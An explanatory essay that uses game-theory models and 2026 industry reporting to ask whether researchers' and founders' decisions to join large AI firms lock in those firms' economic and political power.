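# How individual career and startup choices can lock in the power of large AI firms

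## The claim and the terms it needs

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a few technology companies fund them or supply their computing power. Many researchers, engineers and founders expect these large AI firms to end up with much of the world's wealth and influence, especially if they build labour-replacing AI, which does most paid human work better or more cheaply than people do. Some respond by positioning, which means choosing a job, startup or investment in order to be on the winning side. The claim is that positioning may be sensible for each person, but that these choices together strengthen the large AI firms until nobody can easily undo the result.

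Suppose a researcher has two job offers. A large AI firm offers a high salary, shares, and more computing power than any university could give her. A rival with forty staff offers lower pay, shares that will probably end up worthless, and a real say in what it builds. She would rather there were many AI companies than four, but her decision will hardly affect how many there are and will certainly affect her income, so she joins the large firm. Her classmates reason the same way. A few years later, the rival has closed and the next class of graduates has fewer offers to choose from.

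The argument has three steps:

1. Joining a large AI firm is the best choice for the individual.
2. Many such choices strengthen the large AI firms relative to everyone else.
3. The result becomes hard to reverse.

No single published work sets out the whole chain. Each step has some support of its own, but the links between them are inference.

The financial reward for joining is the easiest part to document, at least in hindsight. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) forecast "thousands of paper millionaires", with gains reaching administrative staff as well as early researchers. The company had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Employees other than the founders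 could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But many of these people joined when the company was worth far less, so the listing is poor evidence of what shares will return to someone who accepts an offer now.

The usual reason for thinking that many individual choices strengthen large firms is that skilled staff are scarce. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), names talent as one of the industry's three bottlenecks, along with computing power and data, and treats competition for it as a barrier to new entrants. If that is right, a researcher who joins a large firm both strengthens it and deprives a possible rival of their skills, though it is less clear how much difference this makes. Based on figures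 in Financial Express, Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about 1,200% higher than in the year before, while its headcount grew by about 170%. This could mean that each researcher now matters more than ever, or that computing power produced most of the growth and staff matter less. Average revenue per employee cannot show which is true, because the claim is about the difference one more hire makes.

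Theory supports the step to irreversibility, but it is mostly about customers and computing power. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes a cumulative advantage in which computing power enables better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. This loop does not include career choices. To add them, one has to show that money alone cannot replace staff.

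### The games behind the argument

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses. When the researcher turns down the small rival, her would-be colleagues there have a worse chance of success and its customers may lose a supplier, but neither loss affects her salary negotiation. Externalities can also be benefits. If she does better work at the large firm, its users gain too. Economists treat effects that work only through prices separately. If the large firm merely outbids the rival because she is more productive there, the rival's loss is real, but in a competitive market it is not a sign that anything has gone wrong. The argument therefore depends on some further harm, such as harm from market power.

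A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player has a move that is best for them whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if everyone makes that move than if no one does. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an offer from the large firm and another from the same small rival. The payoffs below are invented, with Ana's listed first and higher numbers being better.

| | Ben joins the rival | Ben joins the large firm |
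|---|---|---|
| **Ana joins the rival** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana joins the large firm** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben joins the rival, Ana gets 3 by joining him there and 5 by going to the large firm, which must pay her well while it has a competitor. If Ben goes to the large firm, Ana gets 0 alone at a struggling rival and 1 at the large firm, where no competitor is left to bid for either of them. The large firm is better for her either way. Ben faces the same payoffs, so both go to the large firm and each gets 1 instead of 3. Only the order of the payoffs matters. From best to worst, it must be: going to the large firm alone, both joining the rival, both going to the large firm, and joining the rival alone. With thousands of researchers instead of two, each person's share of the damage is almost zero.

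In a coordination game, the best move depends on what others are expected to do, so more than one outcome can be stable. The table becomes such a game if the person who joins the large firm alone gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a rival with both researchers would have become the better employer. Ana should then join the rival if she expects Ben to, and the large firm if she expects him to go there. Either outcome is stable once both expect it, and in a larger group, leaving the worse one requires a critical mass of people to move together. A believable promise from Ben to join the rival would now change Ana's best move, while in the prisoner's dilemma it would only make the large firm more tempting. Which game fits the real choice depends largely on how well people actually do if they join a large firm when most others stay away.

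There may also be no dilemma. If Ana and Ben each got 4 when both joined the large firm, because it builds better products and shares the proceeds, both would have made good decisions. But the table counts only their payoffs. Customers, other workers and citizens could still lose, and the argument would then depend on the externality alone.

Even if most researchers want a market with many employers, they may not act to preserve one. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained this kind of failure in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A market with many employers is a public good for researchers because each benefits from it whether or not she gave up a better offer to preserve it. Each therefore has a reason to free ride, that is, to leave the sacrifice to others. Olson thought the problem grew worse as groups grew larger, so that small groups with much at stake tend to prevail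 over large ones whose members each have little. The handful of large AI firms fits his description of a small group with much at stake very well. Researchers far outnumber the firms, but if INET is right that few people can build the most advanced systems, they are also far fewer than the public at large, so Olson's argument applies less strongly to them than to the public.

An oligopoly is a market in which a few firms hold most of the sales or capacity, though they may still compete fiercely. In October 2024, INET counted at least 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, and reported that some observers thought the leading developers barely covered their variable costs. INET still saw a real risk of oligopoly or monopoly, because training a model has a large one-time cost and running it costs relatively little, which favours the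 firm with the most customers.

Lock-in is an outcome that persists because anyone who left on their own would lose too much, even if most people would prefer a different outcome. A firm that keeps its lead because people like its product best has not locked anyone in. INET uses the term for users who are used to one AI system and would have to spend money and learn a new system to switch. The argument about careers needs a broader meaning, which covers a market where researchers, founders and investors all keep choosing the large firms because everyone else does, or because no alternative is left. Such a market could keep new firms out of the leading group even while the order within the group changes. That order is clearly not fixed. INET listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the smaller laboratories in 2024, and OpenAI has spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic, according to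 *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times.

### Three kinds of concentration

People who say AI is concentrating power may mean that a few firms make most of the sales, control the scarce inputs (staff, computing power and capital), or have outsized influence over laws and public decisions. These forms of concentration often occur together, but one can rise while another falls.

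The difference between a firm's share of sales and its control of inputs is the easiest to see. Marciniak points out that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so customers can have a choice of models even when very few companies own the infrastructure. For example, a business that switches from Google's model to Anthropic's reduces Google's share of model sales. But Google sells Anthropic computing power, and both Google and Amazon held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of the technology industry, made the same point about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap model alarmed investors in January 2025. Cheaper models increase competition among developers, but they also increase use, and the cloud companies collect a fee on much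 of that use. The chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly 17% of its value on the day of the alarm, while Amazon's shares rose.

Political power is the hardest of the three to measure. Marciniak describes one form of it as private governance, in which a company's terms of service and technical standards come to work like public rules because the people under them can neither negotiate nor leave. His article is a narrative review and does not measure how far this has gone. The AI Now Institute goes further and accuses the largest technology companies of "co-opting political processes and media narratives", though its text covers events only up to spring 2025. More recent events suggest that wealth does not reliably bring political standing. In the same month as Anthropic's record listing, the Democrats won a large victory in the US midterm elections. The Korea Times called the winners sceptical of data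 centres and thought that AI had "arguably" helped them. That is one newspaper's reading of an election with many causes, but political support for AI companies may have fallen while their wealth rose.

Wealth and control can also be split within a firm. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, but its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns their joint entity 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares that carries votes only on limited matters. A researcher who joins such a firm may get rich but have very little say over how it uses its power.

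### The size of the firms at the end of 2026

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which cites the company's prospectus. At that rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November that its annualized revenue, a projection from recent sales, was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that it was still $50 billion two months later, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on existing shares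 and $1.5 trillion on all potential shares, by The Tech Portal's figures, and in early December the shares traded 45% higher. SpaceX, which builds rockets and trains the Grok models, had listed in June at about $1.77 trillion. OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. On 1 December it was still seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report based on six unnamed people. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up four companies' guidance for capital spending in 2026 to between $720 billion and $740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta.

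These large sums are weak evidence of lock-in because so much of the money is promised and not yet earned. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing, and OpenAI to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $500 billion of market value in a single day in October. Firms with such obligations could shrink quickly if sales disappointed, but that might not spread power more widely. Marciniak recalls that the networks from the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s stayed valuable after share prices collapsed, and data centres sold off in a crash could well go to the few companies still able to pay for them.

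## The case that joining is a prisoner's dilemma

Some people in the AI industry believe that labour-replacing AI will soon make everyone's place in society permanent, and that the next few years are their last chance to improve their own through work. To them, a job at a large AI firm looks like one of the few ways to secure a good position. But these firms are trying to build labour-replacing AI, so everyone who joins helps bring about the future that made joining seem urgent. If the joiners end up worse off as a result, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

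### Why the chance to get ahead might end

The economic argument for this belief owes much to Rudolf Laine's essay "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", published on 28 December 2024. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Laine soon expanded the argument with Luke Drago. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses "capital" to mean both productive goods, such as factories, data centres and software, and the money that pays for them. A rich person can buy a data centre fairly easily today, but has much more trouble buying brilliant work. Talent is scarce and hard to recognise unless you have some in the same field, and the most talented people often care about things other than money. Investors and acquirers therefore pay very high prices for startups that consist of little more than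 a few good people.

Labour-replacing AI would remove these obstacles. Once an AI system could do the work of a star researcher, anyone with enough computing power could run copies of it instead of searching for rare individuals. The copies would cost less than a person and would not insist on meaningful work. Money would buy results more easily than ever, while most people would lose their main source of bargaining power, the ability to do work that others will pay for.

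People who start with little would also lose the usual ways of rising. An investment fund might launch hundreds of AI-run companies without seeking human founders. Scientists could not make their names with discoveries that AI had made first, and thinkers with new political ideas would struggle to stand out among the many ideas produced by AI. Drago and Laine expect less change in politics, because voters probably want human politicians. They also doubt that governments would redistribute enough wealth to put people on an equal footing. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

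Whoever held substantial capital when labour-replacing AI arrived would keep that advantage permanently. In feudal societies, people traced someone's power to an ancestor who had fought in an important battle. In the future that Drago and Laine describe, the explanation might be "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". The uncle was an employee rather than a founder or executive, and a young engineer can still hope to join the staff before the change comes.

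The prospects for everyone else look worse. States that live on oil revenue often neglect their citizens because they do not need to tax citizens' work, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think that governments and companies living on revenue from AI would have the same reason to stop investing in people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a shorter solo essay that he now marks as out of date, Drago expected the outcome to become fixed within one to five years of such AI becoming widely available. But his own evidence suggests that governments with these incentives can still choose to invest in their people. He quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that earned about the same per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while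 infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

Critics dispute how much capital would matter after such a change and whether the chance to acquire it will end. But the argument about careers only requires people to believe, when they choose a job, that capital will matter a lot and that this chance will end.

Laine and Drago want young people to start companies whose technology keeps people economically relevant, and investors to fund such products. They do not advise anyone to rush into a large AI firm. They ask staff at AI labs to examine their employers' incentives and help build internal governance strong enough to overcome them. They also criticise people who foresee mass automation but expect to be fine themselves, perhaps because they have well-paid lab jobs. Laine said in 2024 that if someone was about to do something ambitious about AI but instead took a job at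 Anthropic to build up savings, he could not blame them much but would still be a little sad.

Some readers might understandably accept the premise and ignore the advice. Starting a company that keeps other people employable is risky, and most of the benefit goes to strangers. If capital is about to matter more than ever, a salary and shares are worth more to the recipient than usual.

### The belief among people choosing jobs

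Jasmine Sun (2026), a journalist in San Francisco, described a theory popular in the industry in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay for the New York Times. The theory is that people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour. After that, according to the theory, the rich will have machines to work for them and everyone else will live on welfare. The word "underclass" became common in the United States in the 1960s, when it described factory workers left behind by automation, but some of the people who now apply it to themselves earn very high salaries.

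Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old startup founder who dropped out of Stanford, told Sun that his peers saw this year as a "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Steven Adler, who used to work on OpenAI's safety team, described the same pressure on people taking jobs at AI labs. He said they expect few chances to make money later, so they take the jobs even if they find it distasteful to profit from technology that its makers say might kill everyone. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, Sun said that people in their twenties commonly say they have to take a job to "escape the permanent underclass".

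The phrase began as a joke. According to City Journal's *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here*, one popular version gave the number of months readers had left to escape, with a blank for their own forecast of when AI would automate almost all work. Sun called the idea a meme and a hyperbole when she spoke to Truex, and did not claim that most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe it. She acknowledges in her essay that most economists and AI experts do not expect it to happen. But almost everywhere, she found a milder belief that AI would, by default, increase inequality and make it harder to move up.

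In a widely shared post, the investor Deedy Das wrote that people in the industry were asking whether it was too late to join Anthropic or OpenAI. They found it hard to concentrate on their work, he said, when they could have retired by joining Anthropic two years earlier. Hindustan Times' *Indian-American exec Deedy Das paints bleak picture of Silicon Valley's AI boom* quotes his estimate that about 10,000 founders and employees of AI companies had each made well over $20 million in five years. Das said this was a rough estimate produced with AI, so it is better evidence of what people in the industry imagine they are missing than of what they would actually earn.

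Sun thinks that the belief moves a lot of people. She told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that people have always liked money, but that so much talent is flowing into a few laboratories because people believe anyone without shares in a leading AI company will lose their economic leverage. This is an informed guess. She interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists for her essay, according to jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, but interviews cannot separate fear of the future from the appeal of high pay and interesting work. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, lists other motives among researchers, including optimism about what AI will do for humanity and a conviction that its progress is inevitable. It seems safe to conclude that some people join for the reason Sun gives, but nobody seems to know how many.

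Sun found a similar attitude among desk workers in China. They assume AI is here to stay, so they think refusing to use it would only hurt their own prospects. Using a tool is a smaller step than joining the company that makes it, but the reasoning is the same. If the change will come whatever one person does, refusing hurts that person and achieves nothing. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they all lose when everyone reasons this way.

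### A game with 100 researchers

Suppose that 100 researchers each have an offer from a large AI firm. Anyone who joins gains 10 but makes the large firms a little stronger. As a result, each of the 100 researchers, including the one who joined, loses 0.3. Both the numbers and the assumption that the loss falls on the researchers are invented.

If a researcher expects 40 of the others to join and stays out herself, she loses 0.3 for each of them and ends up with −12. If she joins, there are 41 joiners, so she gains 10, loses 12.3 and ends up with −2.3. Joining leaves her 9.7 better off, which is the 10 she gains minus the 0.3 she loses from her own decision. The difference would be the same if she expected none of the others to join, or all of them, because their choices reduce her payoff by the same amount whether or not she joins.

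All 100 therefore join. Each gains 10 and loses 30, ending up with −20. If nobody had joined, each would have had 0.

The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let *N* be the number of researchers, *b* the benefit of joining to the person who joins, and *c* the cost that each joiner imposes on every researcher. Joining changes a researcher's own result by *b* − *c*, so it always pays if *b* is greater than *c*. If everyone joins, each ends up with *b* − *Nc*, which is worse than 0 if *b* is less than *Nc*. The researchers are in a prisoner's dilemma when both are true:

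*c* < *b* < *Nc*

In the example, *b* is 10, which lies between *c* (0.3) and *Nc* (30). If *b* fell below *c*, joining would hurt even the person who joined, so nobody would need persuading to stay out. If *b* rose above *Nc*, everyone would be better off if all joined than if none did. With an offer worth 40 instead of 10, each of the 100 would end up with 10. A large firm could therefore end the dilemma by paying enough, and it would still grow just as powerful.

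Thomas Schelling, an American economist, studied dilemmas with many players in the 1970s. He asked how many people would have to stay out together before they did better than if everyone joined. In this example the answer is 34:

| Number who join | Result for each joiner | Result for each who stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 33 | 0.1 | −9.9 |
| 66 | −9.8 | −19.8 |
| 67 | −10.1 | −20.1 |
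| 100 | −20 | – |

If 34 people stay out and the other 66 join, each of the 34 ends up with −19.8, slightly better than the −20 they would get if everyone joined. If only 33 stay out, each of them gets −20.1, which is worse than if everyone joined. Each person who stays out gives up 10 and saves every member of the group 0.3, so it takes 34 people to save each member more than 10. In general, the group staying out must be larger than *b* divided by *c* for its members to do better than if everyone joined.

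People who keep joining do best. When 34 stay out, each of the 66 joiners gets −9.8, which is 10 more than each person whose sacrifice helped them gets. If 67 stay out, the remaining 33 joiners end up slightly better off than if nobody had joined.

This makes any agreement to stay out fragile. The group of 34 has a reason to agree, but a member who breaks the agreement gains 9.7 and leaves the other 33 worse off than if they had never agreed. The group therefore needs enforcement to hold together, unlike a critical mass in a coordination game.

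The example simplifies the job market by treating all researchers alike, though one famous scientist probably strengthens a firm more than dozens of ordinary recruits. It also assumes that the benefit of joining, *b*, stays the same however many others join. If early recruits get most of the shares, or if the alternatives get worse as people leave them, *b* will change with the number of joiners, and whether joining is the best choice might then depend on how many others join.

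### Who bears the harm

The most important assumption is that the researchers harm one another. If the large firms drive smaller employers out of business, fewer companies will compete to hire researchers, which is what happened to Ana and Ben. If Drago and Laine are right that AI will end most routes to independent success, researchers who hope to start their own companies will lose that chance too. And if AI causes a catastrophe, the people who built it will probably be harmed along with everyone else.

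Joining is a prisoner's dilemma only if these losses are greater than what the researchers gain. Someone who makes $20 million by joining is in a dilemma only if everyone's joining costs her more than that, or does some other harm that she would pay that much to avoid. Weaker competition for her work is unlikely to cost her so much, because a market with many smaller employers would have had to make her even richer, and it is hard to see where the money would have come from. The dilemma is more plausible for people who join late, because they may receive much less from their shares and still face whatever market the earlier recruits helped to create.

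Catastrophe is the harm that joiners would most plausibly share. A researcher who thinks the race between AI companies could kill her has a strong reason to want everyone in it, including herself, to slow down. But her own contribution to the danger may be so small that the job still looks worth taking. That would be a true prisoner's dilemma, though it depends on a much more specific fear than the belief that wealth will soon concentrate.

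Sun's reporting mostly describes fears about what will happen to other people. She opens her essay by observing that most people she knows in the industry think the median person is in serious trouble. She also asked researchers at the leading laboratories, off the record, what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old about preparing for the future, and according to Qureshi, almost all of them had no idea. When people in the industry talk about escaping the permanent underclass, they are also afraid for themselves. They fear being left outside, and they hope to avoid that by joining.

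Suppose each researcher who joins does no harm to the other researchers but makes each of 100 members of the public lose 0.3. If all 100 researchers join, each of them gains 10 and each member of the public loses 30. The net loss is still 2,000, but the researchers no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, because they are all better off than if nobody had joined. The losses fall on people who had no part in the decision.

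Many real cases would fall between these two. If each joiner still causes a total harm of 30, shared between the researchers and the public, the researchers come out ahead as long as they bear less than a third of it. They could therefore suffer real losses, and complain about them sincerely, without wishing that they had all stayed out.

The difference determines who would want to change the outcome. In the first version, every researcher would vote for a rule that kept all of them out, because it would leave her with 0 instead of −20. She would only need some assurance that the others would obey it. In the second version, the same rule would leave her 10 worse off. Researchers who agreed to it would be making a sacrifice for others, so most of the pressure for change would have to come from the public.

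In the second version, the public loses 3,000 and the researchers gain only 1,000, so the public could pay every researcher more than the job was worth and still be better off. But the payment would be hard to organise, because Olson's free-rider problem is worst in very large groups. Sun told 80,000 Hours that ordinary people do not know anyone at an AI laboratory and have no direct way to influence one, so some protest against data centres instead. She contrasted them with twentieth-century American factory workers, whose unions could bargain over how employers introduced machines and tie wages to the higher output. Most white-collar workers have no union to do this.

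Harm to the public could still hurt the people who caused it. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, warned in March 2026 that "none of us are going to make any money when the country blows up". A researcher who had worked at two leading AI laboratories told Sun that some colleagues worry about job losses because they care about people, while others worry that unrest would be bad for business. But someone who fears unrest can keep building AI and try to share enough of the proceeds to keep the public calm. In April, OpenAI proposed a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies, along with higher taxes on corporations and a 32-hour working week. When Sun asked which specific bills the company supported, it declined to name any.

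Researchers might also stop out of conscience, which does not require an agreement. In the second version, a researcher who joins gains 10 and the public loses a total of 30. If she cares about a stranger's loss more than a third as much as her own gain, she should stay out, whatever her colleagues do. This assumes that the harm would not happen without her. Many people in the industry think that someone else would do the work anyway. If they are right, her refusal would not prevent the harm.

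Some people join and try to make up for the harm afterwards. According to Sun, Anthropic's employees have committed billions of dollars to nonprofits of their choice, including many that work to prevent disasters caused by AI. These donations could do a great deal of good, and some donors may have taken the job in order to make them. But the donations also depend on the company's success, which gives these employees another reason to want it to keep growing.

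## The case that expectations keep people in place

Many researchers at the large AI firms may want more employers to choose from and more say over what they build. They might leave if enough colleagues left with them, but each stays because she expects the others to stay. If so, they are in a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and a change in what they expect one another to do could lead them to leave.

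The theories behind this argument come from studies of competing technologies, contracts between manufacturers and shops, and riots. Applying them to AI researchers is an inference, and so is the premise that many of these researchers would rather work elsewhere.

### A rival that needs 30 people

Suppose 100 researchers work at a large firm, which pays each of them 8. A rival lab opens and offers all of them jobs. If at least 30 come, the lab can train a competitive model and give each recruit 12, counting pay and influence over the work. If fewer come, the lab fails and its recruits get 0. The numbers are invented.

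| Other researchers who join the rival | Result for someone who joins it | Result for someone who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 28 | 0 | 8 |
| 29 to 99 | 12 | 8 |

Two outcomes are stable. If all 100 stay, each gets 8, and anyone who left alone would get 0. If all 100 go to the rival, each gets 12, and anyone who went back would get 8. Everybody prefers the second outcome, but the first can last as long as people expect it to. The critical mass is 30, because people moving in a group of 29 would lose 8 each, while those moving in a group of 30 would gain 4 each.

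A researcher who is unsure about the others has to weigh the two results. If *p* is the probability that at least 29 others will come, joining the rival is worth 12*p* on average and staying is worth 8. She should move only if

12*p* > 8, which means *p* > 2/3.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose all 100 researchers think the rival has a 60% chance of getting its 30 people. Joining is then worth 7.2 on average, so everyone stays, and the rival fails even though they all thought it would probably succeed.

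Her decision can also depend on small differences in how likely she thinks her colleagues are to leave. If she believes that each of the other 99 has a 25% chance of leaving, and that they decide independently, the chance that at least 29 will leave is only about one in five. If she raises her estimate for each colleague to 35%, that chance rises to about nine in ten. Real colleagues talk to each other and read the same news, so their decisions would not be independent and the chance would rise less sharply.

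The large firm can keep its staff without matching the rival's offer. The confidence a researcher needs before she moves is the firm's pay divided by the rival's, so raising the firm's pay from 8 to 10 would raise it from two thirds to five sixths. The option to return would lower the confidence she needs. If she could go back to the large firm for 5 after the rival failed, joining the rival would be worth 12*p* + 5(1 − *p*), and she should move if *p* was above 3/7, or about 43%. All the researchers who gave the rival a 60% chance would then move.

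### How a small lead can become permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied how one option can pull ahead of another when each improves as more people choose it, a property called increasing returns. His best-known account is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He had already worked out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

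In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Half prefer the first technology and half prefer the second. Each person chooses whichever is better for them at the time, given how many people already use each, and keeps it. At first everyone follows their own taste, so the lead passes back and forth as in a series of coin tosses. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead by chance that even people who would naturally prefer the other choose it, and every later arrival adds to its lead.

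The same could happen with employers. Suppose half of new researchers prefer the work at a large firm and half prefer the work at a rival, and doing the work she prefers is worth 3 to a researcher. Each colleague already at an employer adds another 0.1, perhaps because colleagues share ideas and help attract money for computing power. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the point of no return is the strength of the natural preference divided by the benefit of each extra adopter. Here that is 3 divided by 0.1, or 30, so once either employer is more than 30 people ahead, every new researcher will join it.

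If the two employers start with equal headcounts, each has an even chance of winning, but a lead of ten people raises one employer's chance to about two in three. Arthur called the accidents that produce such leads "small events" because they are too minor to appear in an economist's description of the market. A funding round that closed a month early might give an employer that lead.

Such a lead is hard to undo with money. When the large firm is 50 people ahead, a researcher who prefers the rival's work gains 5 from the extra colleagues at the large firm and loses 3 by giving up the work she prefers, so she is 2 better off there. A grant that let the rival pay her 1 more would not change her mind. Once the lead reached 100, the rival would have to pay her more than 7 extra. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive an option that has fallen behind, but large ones can shift the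 market towards it and drive out the leader.

People in Arthur's basic model look only at how many others have already chosen each option, so it explains how a lead could last even among researchers who never thought about each other's plans. Rational expectations can worsen this lock-in, according to the summary of his 1989 article, and he wrote in 1983 that expectations about which option will prevail can become self-fulfilling "even if founded on very little". A researcher who accepts shares as part of her pay has an obvious reason to guess which employer others will choose. If she and enough others guess the same one, it may win even if it had no lead to begin with.

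Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, however, who never reconsider, researchers change jobs. The benefit of extra colleagues may also level off. Arthur accepted that two technologies could share a market if their advantages levelled off, and that they normally would if each became less attractive with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites are used up. A large AI firm might be similar, since its five-thousandth employee probably gets fewer shares and less influence than its fiftieth. If researchers care more about shares and influence than about having many colleagues, some will keep choosing smaller employers.

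### Why one reluctant person can matter

In the example of the rival lab, all 100 researchers need the same assurance before they move. Real people differ in how much risk they will take. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes these differences by assigning each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will.

He asked readers to imagine 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a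 window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, yet a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

A rival lab could fill up in the same way. Suppose a large firm has 100 researchers. One likes the rival's plans enough to join alone, a second will join once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the thirtieth, who waits for 29. The other 70 also wait for 29, so all 100 end up at the rival. If someone who waits for two colleagues replaces the second researcher, the rival gets only one recruit. An observer might then think that the 99 who stayed liked the large firm, even though all but one of the 100 researchers are the same people who left in the first case. Granovetter warned against inferring people's preferences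 from the outcome for this reason.

Average willingness to leave may also be a poor guide to how many people will leave. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds varied, was just below 12.2, about six people rioted. Just above 12.2, nearly all of them did. If researchers behaved like this, a survey could find the same average willingness to leave at two firms, even though one would go on to lose almost all its researchers and the other very few.

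The people with the lowest thresholds are often those who can best withstand failure. Granovetter suggested that early migrants tend to have more money and psychological resources than later ones, and that teachers without tenure need to see more colleagues on strike before they join. At an AI firm, employees who have already sold shares for a few million dollars could more easily afford to leave first than recent recruits could. A stock market listing might therefore make departures easier, but they would still depend on whether anyone with a low threshold wants to leave.

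Friendships can also help a movement spread or stop it. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have already joined. She knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and their behaviour counts twice as much to her as that of strangers. She therefore acts as if 63 of 120 people, or 52.5%, had joined, and she joins too. A close team at a large firm might likewise leave together when a group of strangers would not. But friendships can also stop a movement that spreads only if each person joins in turn. When Granovetter's colleague simulated the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 and added friendships, most versions usually ended with just one rioter.

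### Paying some people to stay

A large firm might also take deliberate steps to keep a rival below its critical mass. The theory comes from research on exclusive contracts, in which a buyer promises not to deal with a seller's competitors. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a market of 100 customers in which a new seller needs 15 to operate efficiently. If an established monopoly signs up 86, only 14 are left, so no rival enters. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects no rival to enter, so she loses nothing by signing.

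The American legal scholar Robert Bork had argued that such schemes would be unprofitable. *Exclusive Dealing* (Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley, 2013) illustrates his argument with shops that can buy a product for $10 while producers compete, but would have to pay a monopoly $25. Each shop would lose $337.50 by agreeing not to buy elsewhere, and the monopoly would gain only $225 from the agreement, so it could not profitably offer a shop a large enough bonus to sign.

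The calculation changes if a competing producer has large fixed costs and cannot survive on one customer. A shop that expects all the others to sign also expects to pay the monopoly price whether it signs or not, so it will sign for a bonus of $1. If it expects the others to refuse, it will refuse too, because competitors will survive and sell to it for $10. The same contract can therefore be signed by every shop or by none, depending on what the shops expect of each other.

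In the example of the rival lab, the large firm could keep all 100 researchers just as cheaply, without paying any of them more than 8, if nobody expected 29 others to leave. But it might not want to rely on this pessimism, because one famous recruit could quickly make the rival look credible.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston, economists who corrected parts of the original theory in 2000, studied how a firm could exclude rivals by offering different terms to different buyers. The large firm could do the same with its staff. It could give 71 researchers a premium of 4 each, raising their pay to 12 and making staying as good as joining a successful rival. If researchers stay when both options are equally good, only 29 would be left for the rival, one too few. Those 29 would get 0 if they left, so the firm could keep paying them 8. The premiums would cost 71 × 4 = 284, compared with 400 if everyone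 received one.

The papers on exclusion are about buyers, so applying them to employees is an inference. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 2000), a reply to Segal and Whinston, refers to contracts with "customers or suppliers". Employees supply labour, so the extension is reasonable, but they differ from shops in important ways. Non-compete law determines whether an employee's promise not to work for a competitor binds her. A firm can get some of the same effect by granting her shares that she forfeits if she leaves early.

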